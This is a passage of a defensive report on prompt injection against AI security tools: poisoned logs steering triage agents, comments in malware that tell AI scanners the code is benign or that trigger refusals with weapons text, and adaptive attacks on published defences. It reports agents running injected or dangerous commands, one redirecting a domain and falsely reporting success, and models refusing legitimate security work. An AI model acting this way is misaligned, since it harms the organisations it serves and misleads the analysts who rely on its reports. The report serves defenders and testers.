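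Earlier researchers found direct overrides effective, but developers have since trained models to resist them. A vendor's product could therefore pass a test suite made up mainly of well-known overrides and still be vulnerable to false claims of authority. The simulator is still useful for checking that test software runs properly.

The study's own results could go out of date in the same way, because they describe one small model that was already old in 2026. The logs were synthetic and contained no production traffic. The attacker also never saw the model's answers and couldn't adapt to them, and adapting the attacks made a great difference in CAISI's experiment with agents.

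### Newer models that can run commands

The Watchtower model could only write text. ALERT-BENCH let its systems search a SIEM but did not attack them. *LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) tested injections on models that could run commands. The models acted as assistants that debug cloud services. These are engineers' tools rather than SOC products, but they do a similar job of reading logs, working out what went wrong and fixing it.

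Shah wrote 32 injections, many of them disguised as routine repair instructions, and tried each five times on eight models. The test software intercepted every command before it could run. In one version of the test, the models could investigate and fix problems, while in another, Shah told them to report their findings without fixing anything.

| Model | Chose the injected command | Chose any dangerous command | Chose the injected command when told only to report |
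|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Newer models generally did better, but detecting an injection didn't always prevent dangerous actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 71.9% of runs and never chose the injected command, but in 19.4% of runs it chose a dangerous command of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a command as suspicious, removed the part that sent data to an outsider, and tried to run the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

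The middle column should be compared with results on harmless logs. When Shah gave the models ten such logs, Claude Opus 4.6 chose dangerous commands in 18% of runs, slightly more than its 15.6% under attack, so the attack result is weak evidence that the injections influenced it. Llama chose them in 44% of harmless runs, so it would be unsafe with these permissions even without an attack. Sonnet never chose them on harmless logs, so the injections are a more likely cause of its 19.4% under attack.

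Shah also tested guardrails, filters that screen text for injections. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 injections and Google's caught none. Both recognised the same injections without the surrounding log text, so a customer who tested either filter that way would have seen the filter work. Shah works for Amazon, a competitor of both companies, but did the study independently. He wrote all the injections himself and used simple text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous, so the exact rates are less certain than the large differences between models.

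### Attacks on a verdict and attacks on an action

An attack on a verdict usually succeeds when the alert closes and nobody looks at the intrusion. In an attack on an action, the attacker gets the agent to do something the attacker doesn't have permission to do. Nakajima's other demonstrations show that the two need different defences. Besides hiding evidence, the planted text could make the agent accuse a legitimate Windows task, or use Velociraptor to run the attacker's program, reach a second computer and send data out. Restricting the agent to an investigator's permissions prevented the Velociraptor attacks, but not the hidden evidence or the false accusation, because the agent can reach a wrong conclusion without special permissions.

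In Shah's study, instructing models only to report kept most of them from choosing the injected command, but Shah did not measure whether their reports were accurate.

An AI agent's actions can also do damage after other defences have worked. At DEF CON in August 2026, the startup Tenet demonstrated an attack it calls Ghostjacking. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, a Cloudflare firewall blocked a malicious request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent pointed the company's domain settings to the attacker's site and reported the problem as solved. The false report matters as much as the change because it gives the analyst a reason not to check.

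Tenet says the attack worked in nine of ten tries against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With so few tries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Tenet also ran the test itself, in a laboratory, and it sells protection against agents that go wrong. Its researchers developed the attack with a second AI agent, which learned from each refusal what wording the target might accept. Watchtower and LogJack used no such attacker, so their lower rates may understate the risk.

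One way to contain an agent is to let it choose only from a short list of actions. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built a response agent this way in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. It can propose actions such as blocking a network address, stopping a program or disabling a user. The model names only the action and its target. Ordinary software then checks that the target has the right form and writes the command. Three of the four researchers work for Clone Systems, a security vendor.

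In a live exercise with 54 alerts, the agent proposed 41 actions:

- It correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times.
- Once, it proposed stopping a program but took the target from the wrong part of the alert. The researchers say their format check would have rejected this.
- Four times, it proposed blocking an address when the right response was to disable a stolen account.

The researchers conclude that the design contained both kinds of error. The evidence is limited because the agent needed a person's approval for every action, and none of the 41 ran. The paper mentions an injected instruction in only one of the alerts. A format check also can't show whether a valid address is the right one. If an attacker makes the model name the payroll computer, as in LevelBlue's demonstration, the address passes the check and the product could disconnect a healthy machine from the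 network. In the last four cases, the intruder could have returned from another address with the same account.

Koutidis and colleagues also put a guardrail in front of the model, which raised detection of injected text from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines. But most of the test items were requests for harmful content, taken from general-purpose benchmarks and placed inside log entries. Such requests stand out in a log far more than a plausible repair instruction, which may partly explain why Shah's guardrails did so badly. The guardrail also increased the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. That delay would make it easier to flood the product with alerts, as the testers did in the wholesaler exercise.

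A list of permitted actions can also be too strict. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested three small models as agents for running a company's network. Without a defence, 82.5% of 240 attacks led to an unsafe action. Warnings in the prompt and similar measures reduced this to between 18% and 26%, and a second check by a language model reduced it to 10%. A fixed list of permitted actions achieved the lowest rate, 5%, but also blocked every legitimate, approved high-impact change. A SOC that used such a list would need another way to make urgent changes, which an attacker might then target.

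### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C argues that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from its whole input, and labels such as "untrusted data" are just more text in that input.

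He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends using safeguards that don't depend on a language model to limit what the system can do. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several attempts. He is sceptical of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always reword them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he suggests the system may not be a good use for a language model.

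A more optimistic result comes from research on agents that keep a company's IT systems running, which also read logs and take corrective action. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated attack on such agents that needs no prior knowledge of the target, and a defence that cleans the logs first. The paper reports that the defence reliably blocks these attacks without affecting the agents' normal work. This doesn't contradict the NCSC's view, because the defence removes the dangerous text before the model sees it. The defence relies on the fact that user-written text matters little in IT operations. In security work, that text may contain the attack itself, so the same cleaning could remove what the analyst needs.

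David C also relays the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an agent that reads a stranger's log entries from disconnecting a server, or even closing an alert. A SOC could follow it by having a person approve each action the agent proposes, but analysts would save much less time if they had to approve every closed alert. As a compromise, the agent could close low-severity alerts on its own. Something other than the model would then have to set the severity, or an attacker could get the model to downgrade a serious alert and then close it.

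## Language models that inspect code and files

An attacker can usually write only a limited amount in a log field, but controls the entire contents of a malicious file. This lets the attacker add text that doesn't affect how the file runs, such as comments in source code or unused strings in a compiled program. A language model that inspects the file for malware may read this text along with the code.

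### From a file to a verdict

Scanners of this kind differ in detail, but a typical one works in four steps:

1. It extracts text from the file. For a script, this is the source code. For a compiled program, it may be the strings, the names of imported functions and code reconstructed from the machine instructions.
2. It cuts the text to fit the model's context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once.
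3. It sends the text to the model with a question, such as whether the file is malicious.
4. It turns the reply into a verdict that the rest of the product can use.

Suppose a 5 MB script reaches a scanner whose model can read only 1 MB. The scanner sends the first megabyte and asks for a one-word verdict. The product blocks the script if the model replies "malicious" and releases it if the model replies "harmless". But the model may instead reply with a paragraph about why it can't help, and the product needs a rule for that.

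The scanner can fail in three main ways. Text in the file may lead the model to label the file harmless, a forbidden topic may make the model refuse to answer, or the malicious code may get cut off or lost among harmless code. *GuardBreaker* (2026), from the Slovak security company ESET, gives examples of attackers trying all three. Some malicious software packages contained instructions for any model reading them to report the package as clean, and others put forbidden topics ahead of the malicious code. One package repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the context window.

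### Comments that vouch for the code

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes how Cisco Talos tracked text of this kind. The earliest family he lists is FRUITSHELL, a script that opens a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker. It starts with a two-line comment, written for AI systems, that describes the script as performing a harmless calculation, but the script contains no code for that calculation. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four attackers.

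Red teams can be a source of evasion text. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), Talos traced one example to a red-team instructor, and the same text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in an attack. Testers therefore have good reason to keep the exact wording of a successful injection out of their public reports.

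Talos studied 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. In a newsletter published the same day, *Making sure the checks get printed*, Cadieux (2026) gives 35% as the rate for the techniques in general, which makes them sound more effective than they were.

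The 35% is a share of test runs, so it doesn't show how many of the 84 samples got past a product. To apply it to a particular scanner, a buyer would need to know which models and prompts Talos used, how many runs it made, and what counted as a favourable outcome. A refusal and a "harmless" verdict can both favour an attacker, but a product that recognises a refusal can handle it safely.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an older sample, apparently a malware prototype, containing text that tells any model to ignore its previous instructions. In tests, the attack failed against some language models. TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way to tell AI-based detection* reports that Check Point tried an AI analysis system, which detected the malicious file.

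### Cloudflare's experiment

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) gives much more detail about its test. The company runs customers' scripts, called Workers, on its own network. In March 2026, it found one containing thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, claiming that the code was legitimate. The script was one of many that customers were using to route internet traffic through Cloudflare.

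Cloudflare's researchers first tried similar notices at the top of short pieces of code. For most of the cheaper models, the notices made detection more likely. The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 100 complete scripts that Cloudflare considered malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third for proxies or tunnelling. The researchers inserted between 1 and 1,000 comments at random points in each script and asked seven models for a verdict.

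The table shows the share of scripts that each model classified as malicious. Cloudflare does not name the models, but it calls flagship models "frontier" and faster, cheaper ones "non-frontier".

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
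| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty comments hardly changed the seven models' average detection rate, which went from 68% to 67%. A thousand comments raised it to about 75%, probably because several models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. The language of the comments also affected some models' results. With 1,000 comments, the third non-frontier model detected 82% of scripts when the comments were in Russian and 68% when they were in English.

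The first non-frontier model was the main exception, falling from 90% to 67% with 20 comments. But the 90% may not reflect skill. Only 67 of the 100 scripts were 3 MB or smaller, so to reach 90% the model must have flagged about 23 of the larger ones, though it could read at most 376 KB of text. It may have found something suspicious in the part it read, or it may have tended to flag any large script. Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts, so it is impossible to tell which from its figures.

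The experiment also tested the models without the rest of the product. Cloudflare's production blocking rules had already identified all 100 scripts, so the results don't show whether the models would catch scripts that the rules miss.

There is also an unexplained discrepancy in the number of calls. Seven models judging 23 versions of 100 scripts would make 16,100 calls, but Cloudflare reports 18,400, which is what eight models would make.

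### Comment share or file size?

Cloudflare concludes that the comments work best when they make up a tiny part of the file. The models detected 67.3% of scripts without added comments, but only 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file. Detection rose to 77.0% when comments made up 1% to 10%, and to about 98% to 99% when they made up more than 25%. Cloudflare's explanation is that a few comments influence the model without looking suspicious, while a large number reveals the attack.

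File size could produce the same pattern. Suppose 20 comments take up 10 KB. Added to a 50 KB script, they make up a sixth of the finished file, but added to a 4 MB script, only about 0.25%. The group with the lowest comment share therefore contains a disproportionate number of large files, which the models rarely detected even without comments.

Cloudflare's figures by file size make it possible to check this.

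| File size | Scripts | Detected with no comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Twenty comments do not appear to lower detection much on their own. When scripts of similar size are compared, detection rises in two groups, stays the same in one and falls in two. The largest fall, 7.2 percentage points, comes from a group of only three scripts. Weighting each group by its number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of 66.8% without comments and 66.9% with 20.

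A different mix of file sizes would be enough to explain the 53.3%. When scripts had no comments, the models detected about 91% of those up to 3 MB and 17.6% of larger ones. If about half the answers in the lowest comment-share group came from the larger scripts, average detection would be roughly 53% even if comments had no effect. The larger scripts made up a third of the collection, and they would be more common in that group for the reason above.

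File size probably also explains much of the 98% to 99% detection rate for files in which comments made up more than a quarter of the content. Comments reach that share most easily when the original file is small, and the models detected nearly all the small scripts anyway.

The comments may still have had a small effect on large files. With 20 comments, detection of scripts over 3 MB fell by about five percentage points, but detection of the smallest scripts rose by about as much, so the drop could also be chance. Cloudflare would need to publish detection rates by comment share within each size group to settle this. The existing figures give little support for a "bypass zone" below 1%.

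### Code the model never reads

The difference between small and large scripts is much greater than any average effect of the comments. Cloudflare describes malicious code buried in bundles of legitimate library code. Some of the malicious code sent stolen data through the messaging service Telegram. Cloudflare gives two explanations for why the models missed such code.

A scanner can miss malicious code in a long file because of truncation or dilution. In truncation, the scanner cuts the file to fit the model's context window, and the malicious code may be in the part it leaves out. In dilution, the model receives the malicious code but fails to detect it among thousands of lines of harmless code.

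Cloudflare's results for the largest files don't separate the effects of truncation and dilution. The models' limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, so none could read all of a script over 3 MB. Cloudflare shortened 47 scripts for at least some models, and 46 scripts were larger than 500 KB, so truncation probably affected nearly all the large files. Some models could have read many of the scripts between 500 KB and 3 MB in full, but Cloudflare gives only average results for these sizes, so the effect of dilution remains uncertain.

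The researchers also varied the comments but not the amount of library code, so the large scripts may have differed from the small ones in ways other than size. A tunnelling program, for example, might be harder to recognise as abuse than a fake sign-in page, regardless of size.

A better test would use several versions of the same script. The testers could start with a short malicious script that the model detects and add harmless library code without exceeding the context window. If the model then misses the malicious code, dilution is the likely cause. If detection fails only when the scanner leaves the malicious code out of the model's input, the cause is truncation. The testers should log the exact text the model receives in each test, and run the same tests on harmless scripts to measure false alarms.

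Truncation and dilution need different fixes. A scanner can reduce truncation by sending a large file in several parts, though this costs more and can separate pieces of code that look suspicious only together. To reduce dilution, the scanner should separate the customer's own code from known library code and concentrate on the customer's code. Cloudflare recommends something similar. The scanner would have to check that each library matches a genuine copy, since an attacker could alter one line of a well-known library and keep its name.

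Truncation is hard to notice because the model's reply looks normal. A model with a 376 KB input limit can process at most an eighth of a 3 MB file, but it can still return a verdict of "harmless". The product should record how much of the file the model received and treat a "harmless" verdict based on a small part of it as incomplete.

### Text meant to provoke a refusal

Language models refuse some requests because their developers train them not to help with dangerous subjects, and providers may add separate filters. An attacker can try to trigger these safeguards by putting text about a forbidden topic in a malicious file. The attack works if the model stops before it reports the malware, even if it hasn't classified the file as harmless.

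ESET calls this technique GuardBreaker and found it in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, which the group uses to deliver more malware. A comment in the script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon and had no effect on how the script ran.

According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026), ESET believes the comment was meant to draw an AI system's attention and stop it from analysing the rest of the script. ESET's account and the press reports describe this aim but give no measured effect, such as how many models refused or whether a scanner in Ukraine missed the script. ESET also infers that the attackers expected the target to use AI in its defences. That is plausible, but adding a comment takes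 almost no effort, so the attackers may have included it just in case.

Other attackers had used the same idea earlier. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes malware that began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons, followed by the malicious code. In The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026), the security company Socket explains that this targets scanners that send the beginning of a file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted. Socket says weak scanners may refuse, become confused or reach a verdict before they get to the malware, but doesn't say how often this happened.

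Models can also refuse legitimate security work when nobody is attacking them, as some did in Talos's comparison of models for SOCs. In an August newsletter, Cisco Talos warns that refusals can slow or halt an investigation, and that handing the case to a person may give the attacker time to finish. Talos argues that security teams should be able to set their own safeguards and temporarily remove specific ones when authorised, instead of relying on the model provider's rules. This could reduce refusals, but it wouldn't help with text that persuades the model or code that it never reads. The provider would also have to trust that the person removing a safeguard was a defender.

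### When the scanner gives no usable answer

Whether a refusal is harmless or serious depends on the rule that reads the model's reply. Let *m* be the share of malicious files that the model calls harmless, and *n* the share for which it gives no usable answer. If no other stage of the product intervenes:

- missed detections when the product fails open = *m* + *n*
- missed detections when the product fails closed = *m*

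Suppose an attacker adds text to a set of malicious files, and the model calls 5% of them harmless and refuses to judge 40%. A product that fails open also releases the files the model refused to judge, so 45% get through and a refusal helps the attacker as much as a harmless verdict. If the product fails closed, it blocks the refused files and only 5% get through.

Failing closed also holds some harmless files, because models sometimes fail to answer on them. If a company scans 100,000 harmless files a day and gets no usable answer for 0.2% of them, it holds 200 of them a day. Legitimate nuclear engineering software might trigger more refusals than accounting software. An attacker could also submit harmless files designed to cause refusals and fill the review queue.

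A third option is to send the file for more checks, for example by a sandbox, another model or a person. ESET gives similar advice, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese trade-press report. ESET recommends that no single language model decide whether code is safe, and that a missing answer trigger further checks. It also advises companies to find out what their tool inspects, where it fits into the decision, and what happens when it refuses or can't finish.

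Juraj Janosik, who leads AI at ESET, told Help Net Security that some of these other layers may be cheaper and more reliable than more complex AI models. ESET sells products with many layers, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the calculation above supports the basic point. The extra checks should have a time limit, and the product needs to keep holding the file if they exceed it, because otherwise it still fails open, only later.

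In Cloudflare's experiment, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals when scripts contained 1,000 comments. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from its figures on comment share, so the 98.9% detection rate for files that were mostly comments covers only valid answers. A product still has to handle invalid answers, so a red team should count them separately and trace each one to the product's final action.

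Testers should also check how the software interprets the model's replies. For instance, a product might search each reply for the word "malicious" and release the file if the word is absent. It would fail open whenever the model refused without using that word, even if its documentation says it holds files it can't scan. A refusal could also mention malicious code in general, and the product would block the file for the wrong reason.

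### Can the injected text give the malware away?

Text that attackers write for a language model has a weakness because defenders can read it too. Fetterman argues that it must always be plain text and is therefore always detectable. Cadieux recommends treating commands addressed to analysis systems as suspicious when they appear inside a program. If attackers copy a comment word for word, as they did with FRUITSHELL's, an ordinary text search can catch it without a language model.

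Cloudflare's results give this idea some support, since large numbers of comments raised detection for most models. But "always detectable" is too strong. A model must be able to read the text, but a search program must also recognise what it means, and attackers can reword an instruction, translate it or make it look like ordinary documentation. Talos finds its samples partly by searching for such text, so its collection can't show how often attackers use wording that the search misses.

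Legitimate software can contain similar text, because developers write instructions for AI coding assistants and programs that use language models often include prompts. Cloudflare warns that scanners could misclassify legitimate AI applications because of overzealous documentation or instructions. An instruction to an AI system should therefore lead to closer inspection, while a false claim about what the code does is stronger evidence of malice. FRUITSHELL's comment is suspicious mainly because it describes a calculation that the code doesn't perform.

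Cloudflare also recommends removing comments before giving the code to the model. It calls this highly effective but reports no test of it, and based on its own figures, the average benefit would probably be small for files with 20 comments. Removing comments also discards any text addressed to an AI system, which is a warning sign. The scanner can keep this evidence by using ordinary software to search the comments and record any such text before sending the code without comments to the model.

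This is harder with compiled programs, where the injected text may be in a string. As with log entries, deleting the attacker's text could remove evidence, and the scanner may be unable to tell whether the program ever uses the string. Fetterman advises treating text from a sample as evidence and never as an instruction, though current language models can't reliably distinguish the two. The product can still prevent the text from determining the outcome alone, for example by requiring another check before releasing a file that contains instructions for an AI system.

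## Scoring results, repairing faults and testing again

If a vendor calculates its product's detection rate from how often each stage catches malware, the result can be accurate for ordinary files but badly wrong for an attacker's, because one attack can change the rates of several stages at once.

### From component scores to a product score

Consider an invented email scanner. Signatures catch 40% of malicious attachments, and a router sends the rest to specialised scanners. It picks the right scanner 98% of the time. The right scanner catches 95% of the files it receives, but a wrong one catches only 10%. If *a* is the share of files that signatures catch, and *r* is the share of the others that the router sends to the right scanner, the product catches

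*D* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × [0.95*r* + 0.10(1 − *r*)]

For ordinary malware, this gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.933, or about 96%.

Now suppose an attacker uses only new files, which match no signature, and alters them so that the router sends 90% of them to the wrong scanner. Then *a* = 0 and *r* = 0.10, and the product catches 18.5% of them. The specialised scanner has not changed, so a test of it alone on correctly routed files would still measure 95%.

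The vendor could add a later control, such as a sandbox, that catches half of what the earlier stages miss.

| | Ordinary malware | The attacker's files |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by signatures | 40% | 0% |
| Sent to the right scanner | 98% | 10% |
| Caught by the product | 96% | 18.5% |
| Caught with the later control | 98% | 59% |

The improved product misses about 41% of this attacker's files. Multiplying the average miss rates (0.60 for signatures, 0.067 for routing and scanning, and 0.50 for the later control) gives an estimate of only about 2% for malware overall.

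Average miss rates mislead here because they describe ordinary files, which are not what the attacker sends. For two stages, A and B, the correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If two stages, A and B, each miss 10% of files and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of files get past both. But if the same alteration tends to fool both stages, so that B misses 80% of the files A missed, 8% get past both. In the *SLIFER* experiments, some changes aimed at a classifier also evaded signature detection.

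Even the 59% figure holds only if the attacker's files are no harder for the later control to catch than other files. If the control caught only a tenth of them, the product would catch about 27%. Testers should therefore run the altered files through the whole product and record which stage, if any, stops each one.

### Component, product and final harm

An attack can succeed against a component without achieving anything the attacker wants, so testers should report success separately at each level.

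| Level | What counts as success in the email example |
|---|---|
| Component | The router gives a working malicious file the wrong type |
| Product | The file reaches an employee's inbox |
| Final harm | The attacker steals data before the security team intervenes |

In the Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues measured a success rate only at the first level. They tested the second level with one PDF and did not test the third.

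An attack success rate also depends on which files it counts. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), the rate covers only files that the detector caught before the attack. This keeps malware the detector already missed from counting as attack successes, but it can make a poor detector look strong. If a detector catches a share *T* of malware without an attack, and the attack succeeds on a share *A* of those files, the detector catches *T*(1 − *A*) under attack.

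Li and colleagues tried several ways to strengthen a Windows malware detector that its owners update every month. One of their attacks, MalGuise, changes the path a program's code takes without changing what the program does. The table compares the original detector with two versions trained on malware that MalGuise had altered.

| Training | Malware caught without an attack | Attack success rate | Estimated share caught under attack |
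|---|---|---|---|
| No altered malware | 70.3% | 12.9% | 61% |
| Recent malware altered | 70.0% | 5.1% | 66% |
| Recent and older malware altered | 31.3% | 3.2% | 30% |

The last version has the lowest attack success rate but catches less than half as much malware as the others. The final column is an estimate because Li and colleagues measured attack success only on files that all nine versions in their study had caught. They did this so that every version faced the same attacks, but it limited the test to the most easily detected malware. In one month, only 54 files were left at the strictest threshold.

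Testers should report an attack's success rate along with the hours of human work, queries, computing cost, access and knowledge it required. A 10% success rate could be alarming if each attempt costs a fraction of a cent, but tolerable if each takes a specialist a month.

Time to detection matters too. Two products may deliver the same malicious email, but one may remove it ten minutes later while the other never does. Testers should report the median time to detection and the number of attacks that nobody detected during the test, because an average over only the detected attacks would leave out the worst cases. Blocked attacks can also cause delays. Ponte and colleagues found that attacks on their experimental detector made it less responsive as well as less accurate.

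### What 120 attempts can establish

In the log-triage study by Pandey and Bhujang, a false claim of authority got 82 of 120 malicious log entries labelled benign. The measured rate is *p* = 82/120, or 68.3%, but another 120 entries would probably give a slightly different result. A common approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.683 ± 0.083

or about 60% to 77%. If a repair reduced the count from 82 to 75, the difference could easily be due to chance. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many attempts.

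Direct overrides succeeded in none of 120 attempts, but the true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, the chance of no successes would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.5%, so a higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the result. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, but the entries in this study came from templates. If entries from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, 120 entries provide less evidence than the formulas assume, so the uncertainty is greater.

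The 2.5% bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test. An adaptive attacker searches for a wording that works and then reuses it. Suppose 1% of the wordings an attacker might try would work. A test of 120 random wordings has about a 30% chance of finding none of them, but an attacker who tries 1,000 will almost certainly find at least one. The customer's risk therefore depends on how well the attacker's best wording works, and a random sample may not include it.

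### Defences against attackers who adapt

Published defences have often looked strong because their developers tested them with fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences for language models, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from obtaining harmful content. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose an attack suited to each defence, improved it using the results of earlier attempts, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

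| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of an adaptive automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to screen text | Above 90% for each |
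| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to screen text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

With fixed attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against the first two defences, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

MELON illustrates why an attacker's knowledge of the defence matters. It runs an agent once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material probably contains an instruction. Attackers who knew this could write an instruction that took effect only in the first run.

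The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded on each task. Comparing hundreds of people with one program favours the people, but the result suggests that a vendor shouldn't rely on automated attacks alone.

Attackers in these experiments had plenty of computing power and could see the detectors' confidence scores. The results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not how much a criminal would have to spend to defeat them. The researchers tested chatbots and simulated agents, not SOC products. They also used different tests for different defences, so the percentages are a poor guide to which defence is best.

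*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight published defences against indirect prompt injection more than half the time. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model revised its attempts to extract secrets from another model over hundreds of rounds. The attacking model eventually defeated every defence that relied on the target model to protect itself, but ordinary software that checked the target's answers before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

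That success may be hard to repeat in triage. Software can search an answer for a secret it already knows, but a false verdict of "harmless" looks the same as a true one. The software would need independent evidence to check the verdict.

Researchers disagree about how much combining defences helps. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that several detectors that work in different ways are harder to evade than one stronger detector. In the experiments in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacks got past combinations of detectors. But three of the four detectors were the same type of language model, trained on similar mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks, so they may have shared many weaknesses. To find out whether a second detector helps, a vendor should measure how many of the attacks that get past the first detector are stopped by the second.

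### The price of a repair

A repair that makes a detector more sensitive will usually cause more false alarms. If a product scans a million harmless files a day, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.3% increases false alarms from 1,000 to 3,000 a day. Reviewing the additional 2,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts, every day.

Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how common the attack is. Suppose the product also receives 1,000 malicious files a day, and the repair raises detection of one kind of altered file from 59% to 80%. If every malicious file uses that alteration, the repair catches 210 more a day, with about ten additional false alarms for each. If only 5% use it, the repair catches about ten more a day, with about 190 additional false alarms for each. A company might still accept that many false alarms if the rare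 attack could shut down a hospital or a factory.

Comparisons between repairs should use the same false-alarm rate, because otherwise a vendor could raise detection by lowering the threshold. Li and colleagues set a separate threshold for each version of their detector so that all versions had the same false-alarm rate, either 0.5%, 1% or 2%. They describe these rates as typical for malware detectors, but a detector scanning a million harmless files a day would produce between 5,000 and 20,000 false alarms at these rates.

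The cost can also appear as missed malware. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, redesigned an Android malware detector to resist attacks that add harmless-looking code. Many detectors add up evidence for and against malice. If one feature adds 5 points and each harmless-looking feature subtracts 2, three additions bring the total down to −1. The new detector, MalSets, instead calculates 200 indicators and keeps the highest value that any single feature gives each one. It then combines these indicators without negative weights, so for any app *S* and any added features *o*,

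*f*(*S* ∪ *o*) ≥ *f*(*S*)

where *f* is the malware score. Adding features can raise the score but never lower it.

None of the five kinds of attack that Herzog and colleagues tried evaded MalSets. The strongest attack evaded a similar model without the restriction on weights 96.5% of the time, but that model had a better F1 score on unaltered apps, 48.1% compared with 38.4%. MalSets can't use harmless features as evidence that an app is harmless, even when nobody has planted them.

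The researchers tried a partial version of the repair on an older detector, removing negative weights only from its last layer. The detector's F1 score fell from 37.5% to 17.5%, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time because attackers could reduce the evidence before it reached the last layer.

The guarantee covers only attacks that add features, not those that remove suspicious features from working malware or poison the training data. The researchers also simulated the attacks using the recorded effects of pieces of code and tested only Android apps from one store.

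Failing closed also has a drawback. *SLIFER* concludes that it is better to treat files its detector can't analyse as harmless, because flagging them would drastically increase false alarms. Before choosing either rule, a vendor should measure how many ordinary files cause failures and how easily an attacker can cause one.

### Choosing what to change

Retraining the model is only one way to repair a product.

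| Repair | Example | Possible cost | When to test it again |
|---|---|---|---|
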